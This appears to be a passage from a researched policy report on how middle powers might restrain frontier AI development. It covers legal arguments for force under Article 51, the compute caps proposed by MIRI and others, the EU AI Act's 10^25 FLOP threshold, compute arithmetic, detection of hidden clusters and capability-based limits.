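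Countries outside such a coalition can't rely on access either, as Washington's temporary block on Fable 5 showed. Brookings, an American think tank, says the order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. That weakens the case for staying on good terms with Washington to keep access to American AI, but several middle powers seem to have drawn the opposite conclusion. Brookings reports that some have joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains.

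### Could members lawfully use force?

The last resort is the most controversial part of the agreement. Members would recognise "egregiously dangerous" AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would allow them to claim a right of self-defence before being attacked.

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, with an exception in Article 51 for self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Many governments and lawyers extend this exception to attacks that are about to happen, but the traditional standard requires the need for self-defence to be immediate and leave no other choice. A training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, and even experts who fear ASI disagree about when a system would become dangerous.

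Middle powers can't solve this problem by agreeing on a new definition among themselves. A treaty does not bind states that haven't joined it, and the Charter takes precedence over conflicting treaties. The clause could help members coordinate and explain their actions, but it would not by itself make a strike on an American data centre legal. The authors acknowledge that their measures depart significantly from established customs. They justify this by the stakes and by their claim that the leader's advantage in automated AI research can only grow.

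*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also makes this legal argument, invoking Article 51. Its Article XII authorises "tailored" protective actions to prevent ASI. The drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law.

Even if force were legal, it could start a war that middle powers would lose. The agreement puts many economic penalties before any use of force, which partly answers the authors' earlier doubts about nuclear threats. But a threat to use force is still hard to make credible, because members would have to decide that a particular project justified attacking a nuclear power, and the target would have to believe they would attack.

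The IAPS analysis of deterrence discusses a better-known version of the idea, in which great powers use cyberattacks or strikes on data centres and their energy supply to stop each other from racing to ASI. Most members of a middle-power coalition could not threaten a superpower with comparable retaliation if the conflict escalated, as a rival superpower could, and many rely on the United States for their defence.

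### What else could middle powers do?

Most other advice to middle powers assumes that AI development will continue. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends "sovereign AI" strategies, which let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. Countries could specialise in one part of the supply chain, pool resources with allies, or work with leading companies on smaller, more efficient models, without having to build a rival to the best American models.

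*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* makes the more ambitious proposal that middle powers build advanced AI together, citing the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Brookings thinks that no coalition of middle powers could match the superpowers' spending, but that separate national projects are even less likely to change the balance. For Behrens and her co-authors, a successful joint project would be a problem because it would add another competitor to the race.

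Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, prefers its strategy, in which middle powers bargain with the United States for access to frontier AI instead of building their own. Besides the industrial leverage and kill switches, they would keep the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. They would use all this leverage to make sure that superintelligence, once developed, refuses orders to crush them. They could also demand a pause, though the United States might refuse. Davidson's plan asks much less of governments than an embargo would. But it works only if developers can make a superintelligence reliably refuse such orders, and Behrens and her co-authors doubt that anyone knows how to control one.

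Leicht thinks middle powers should give up on influencing frontier development for now and prepare for its effects. In Leicht's view, they should defend themselves against criminals and terrorists who use AI, and find ways to sustain their economies if revenue moves from domestic workers to American companies. Governments can do much of this alone, and it would be useful even if ASI never arrives, but it would not protect them from an uncontrollable ASI built elsewhere.

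Leicht thinks middle powers might one day try to halt AI development. If AI threatens them badly enough, countries with important positions in the chip supply chain could use those positions to try to stop it, even though he considers that "economically suicidal". He regards such an attempt as a danger that better national AI strategies could prevent, whereas Behrens and her co-authors want governments to organise one in advance.

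## Where do compute caps and the EU AI Act fit in?

Compute caps appear in Behrens's work as part of the verification framework that the middle-power agreement relies on. As an example of such a framework, she and her co-authors cite Articles IV to IX of the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Their own summary of the agreement gives no compute figure, so the 10^24 limit is MIRI's. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but companies may train models above it if they accept extra duties.

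### The limits in MIRI's draft

Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must open its code and data to inspectors, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written permission before starting. Smaller runs need no permission. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement.

The other articles are meant to make these limits enforceable. States would move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into monitored sites, track new chips, check how the chips are used, and restrict research into better algorithms. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be too slow to help much in breaking the ban.

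Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, and they want to stop a dangerous system before it exists. A government can count compute in advance. They chose 10^24 FLOP because they did not expect models of that size to be dangerous with the algorithms of 2025, and they wanted a margin for better algorithms. The cap was strict even then. Between 50 and 100 existing models exceeded it, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier at the time, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Reaching the lower figure, 10^22 FLOP, takes 16 H100s about a week, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed it by accident.

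They describe these numbers as guesses that negotiators should revise. The draft also allows exemptions, even above the cap, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

Under Article IV, every monitored training run needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and the United States and China are the only initial members of the council that oversees the agreement. This fits badly with the middle-power plan, because Behrens and her co-authors want a coalition that can start without either country. The coalition could adopt MIRI's figures, but it would need its own rules about who inspects and who decides.

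### An earlier cap from Miotti

Behrens's co-author Andrea Miotti proposed the same cap two years before MIRI did. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which Behrens did not work on, Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a ban at 10^24 FLOP and regulation from 10^21.

Miotti and Wasil's treaty is stricter than MIRI's draft in one respect. It bans possessing and using systems above the cap as well as training them, while MIRI would let people keep using existing models. It also bans human-level AI and superintelligence outright, however little compute they take. Governments would review the cap at least once a year, and an international agency could lift it after finding compelling evidence that the agency could build such systems safely.

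*A Narrow Path*, a later plan by Miotti and three other authors, has a much higher cap. It bans training only above 10^27 FLOP, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of several proposals by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026).

| Proposal or law | Monitoring, licensing or other duties from | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 10^21 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
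| MIRI's draft | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | No ban |

Miotti has put his name to two compute caps that differ by a factor of a thousand, so his 2023 position doesn't show which cap Behrens would choose.

### How quickly would a cap go out of date?

A common rule of thumb shows where a particular model would fall:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes a prediction and four more when the learning algorithm works out how to correct it. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

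6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is more than six times MIRI's cap but below the EU's threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), part of the European Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, discusses this kind of estimate alongside one based on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. Both estimates are harder to make for complex designs. For example, some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the rule should count only that fraction.

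Better algorithms would soon bring the same capability under the cap. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, developers could match the 70-billion-parameter model with 10^24 FLOP after about 20 months, and a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fit under the cap in a little over four years. At a tenfold yearly improvement, those times would be under ten months and two years. The tenfold rate is only an illustration, but the 2024 estimate may well be too low now that AI does a growing share of AI research.

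A cap therefore slows progress without stopping it, as Finke (2026) also points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually ordinary consumer computers. MIRI proposes restricting the research as well. In its draft, MIRI treats interviews and whistleblower schemes as practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. That argument gets weaker as AI systems take over more of the work, because a small team using many of these systems leaves fewer people to interview.

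Sudden breakthroughs are harder to plan for than steady progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that would leave negotiators little time to agree on a new limit.

An agreement also needs a way to relax the cap if AI becomes safer. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the cap in steps. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. The other members would therefore have some time to react if a country outside the agreement started catching up.

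### What the AI Act does above 10^25 FLOP

The Act calls its higher-risk class general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and that a model that passes the compute threshold is only presumed to have them. The developer can contest this presumption, and the Commission can also put a model that used less compute in the class. The extra duties for this class do not limit how large a model the developer trains next.

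In 2023, when the EU was negotiating these rules, France, Germany and Italy wanted only codes of conduct for foundation models, the term then used for the large models behind products like ChatGPT. ControlAI campaigned against exempting these models, but no source found connects Behrens to the campaign. Google (2023) argued that any extra tier of rules should depend on tests of what models can do, with voluntary codes settling the details. The final Act kept binding duties and a compute threshold.

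The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Enforcement began a year later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or 15 million euros. This year's amendments to the Act postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, but not the rules for general-purpose models.

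In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there were and what the companies changed afterwards. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, which points out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about compute use itself. An October issue, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism that the Commission is enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

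The threshold is also becoming outdated. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 FLOP, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 with regular reviews. Raising it makes sense for a rule meant to direct regulators' attention to a few leading models, but a cap meant to limit dangerous capabilities would have to fall as algorithms improve.

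### What would a European cap have to add?

No AI Act proposal signed by Behrens has turned up. Her colleague Juijn proposed a compute oversight system that would begin with the EU and the United States and later include other G7 countries. Governments would monitor the largest AI clusters and training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and share important findings. This monitoring would help states enforce a compute cap, but the proposal doesn't include one.

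A cap would need new legislation, since the Commission alone can update the Act's compute threshold but can't turn it into a ban. The law would have to prohibit training runs above the cap, whatever the developer's safety tests show. It would also have to stop those runs before they finished, so developers would need to declare large runs in advance, and an authority would need the power to refuse them or shut them down. A fine of 3% of turnover is a weak deterrent if a company thinks it is about to build superintelligence.

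Most of the largest training runs happen outside Europe, where EU inspectors have no power to enter a data centre. The EU could still exclude any model trained above the cap from its market. It might also be able to reach models that companies keep for internal use, which Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* may already fall under the Act. But a company could give up its European customers and carry on training above the cap. It would lose more under the middle-power agreement, whose trade restrictions would also close other markets and could cut off its supply of chips.

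A cap would also require independent measurement. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own compute figures. That may be adequate when a high figure only means more paperwork. But if a high figure made a project illegal, developers would have a much stronger reason to understate it or to split one run across several companies or countries.

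### Compute spent after pre-training

Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Caputo warned in early 2025 that rules based on the scale of pre-training could miss progress from other sources, especially "reasoning" models that use more compute on each answer. A developer might stay under a cap during pre-training and then make the model far more capable by other means.

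MIRI's draft deals with part of this problem. Its definition of a training run includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Its cap of 10^23 FLOP limits how much anyone can improve older models. The AI Act refers to the cumulative compute used for training, which can also cover these later stages. Neither counts the compute used to run a finished model. A company could therefore run the same model for longer on each problem, or run thousands of copies of it together, without getting closer to either threshold.

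Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could undermine their plan. They write that if a model that can automate much of AI research already exists, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, with far more intrusive checks. When they wrote this in 2025, such a model still seemed some way off.

This is a bigger problem for a cap now than it was then. A ban on new training above 10^24 FLOP would leave today's much larger models running, and they could help find better algorithms that make the cap obsolete. MIRI's research restrictions would forbid that work, but inspectors would have to distinguish it from the ordinary programming that the same models do.

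### Could somebody train a model in secret?

Koopmanschap and Barten looked at how small a facility can get before inspectors can no longer find it. Satellites can reliably spot a site with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, mainly because of its cooling equipment. At a site with 1,000, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The next table shows how long such clusters would take to exceed two of the proposed caps, using MIRI's figure of about 10^15 operations a second for each chip.

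| Hidden cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 4 months |

These times assume peak speed, and real runs would take perhaps two or three times as long. Even so, a cluster too small for satellites to identify could exceed MIRI's cap within weeks. The cap in *A Narrow Path* is much easier to enforce, because exceeding it in a reasonable time takes an enormous site, but it allows training runs that use a thousand times as much compute. Negotiators would have to weigh easier enforcement against the risk that a higher cap permits dangerous AI.

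The main reply is that inspectors can look for chips as well as buildings. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the specialised memory they need, so an agreement could track each new chip from the factory. Existing chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. They also think intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can, but they can't rule out that an owner could hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

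Checking known sites is easier, though the best tools for it don't exist yet. Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. Meters built into chips, which would count operations directly, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. That total of five and a half to eight years is a long time if superintelligence could arrive sooner.

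MIRI's draft would start without them, using inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. If the inspectors can't verify what a site is doing, the site must switch its chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work for sites that inspectors know about. It would be expensive and intrusive, and they deliberately don't address whether governments and companies would accept it.

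### Could states limit capability instead?

Google argued in 2023 that regulators should look at what a model can do. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, still considered compute the best available measure for identifying models that need scrutiny. Their case is strongest for using compute as an initial filter. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, likewise combine a compute threshold with audits, after which a network of public institutes could order a pause. They acknowledge that capability tests are still immature and that rewording a question can change the result.

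A capability limit needs a metric that everyone can calculate the same way. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of four is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens each time, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

One clear advantage of a perplexity limit is that, unlike a FLOP cap, it still covers a model when a better algorithm produces the same predictions with a tenth of the computation.

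Caputo notes that a model's prediction error, from which perplexity is calculated, tracks its practical abilities reasonably well. But a model can learn to complete long tasks through trial and reward without getting better at predicting text, so a perplexity limit would miss those gains, much as rules based on pre-training do.

A red line based on perplexity would also be difficult for a middle-power coalition to enforce. To measure perplexity, an inspector needs access to the finished model and a test that its developer hasn't prepared for. The coalition would often be dealing with countries that refuse to cooperate and so wouldn't give inspectors that access, but it might still be able to count their chips and watch their data centres from outside.
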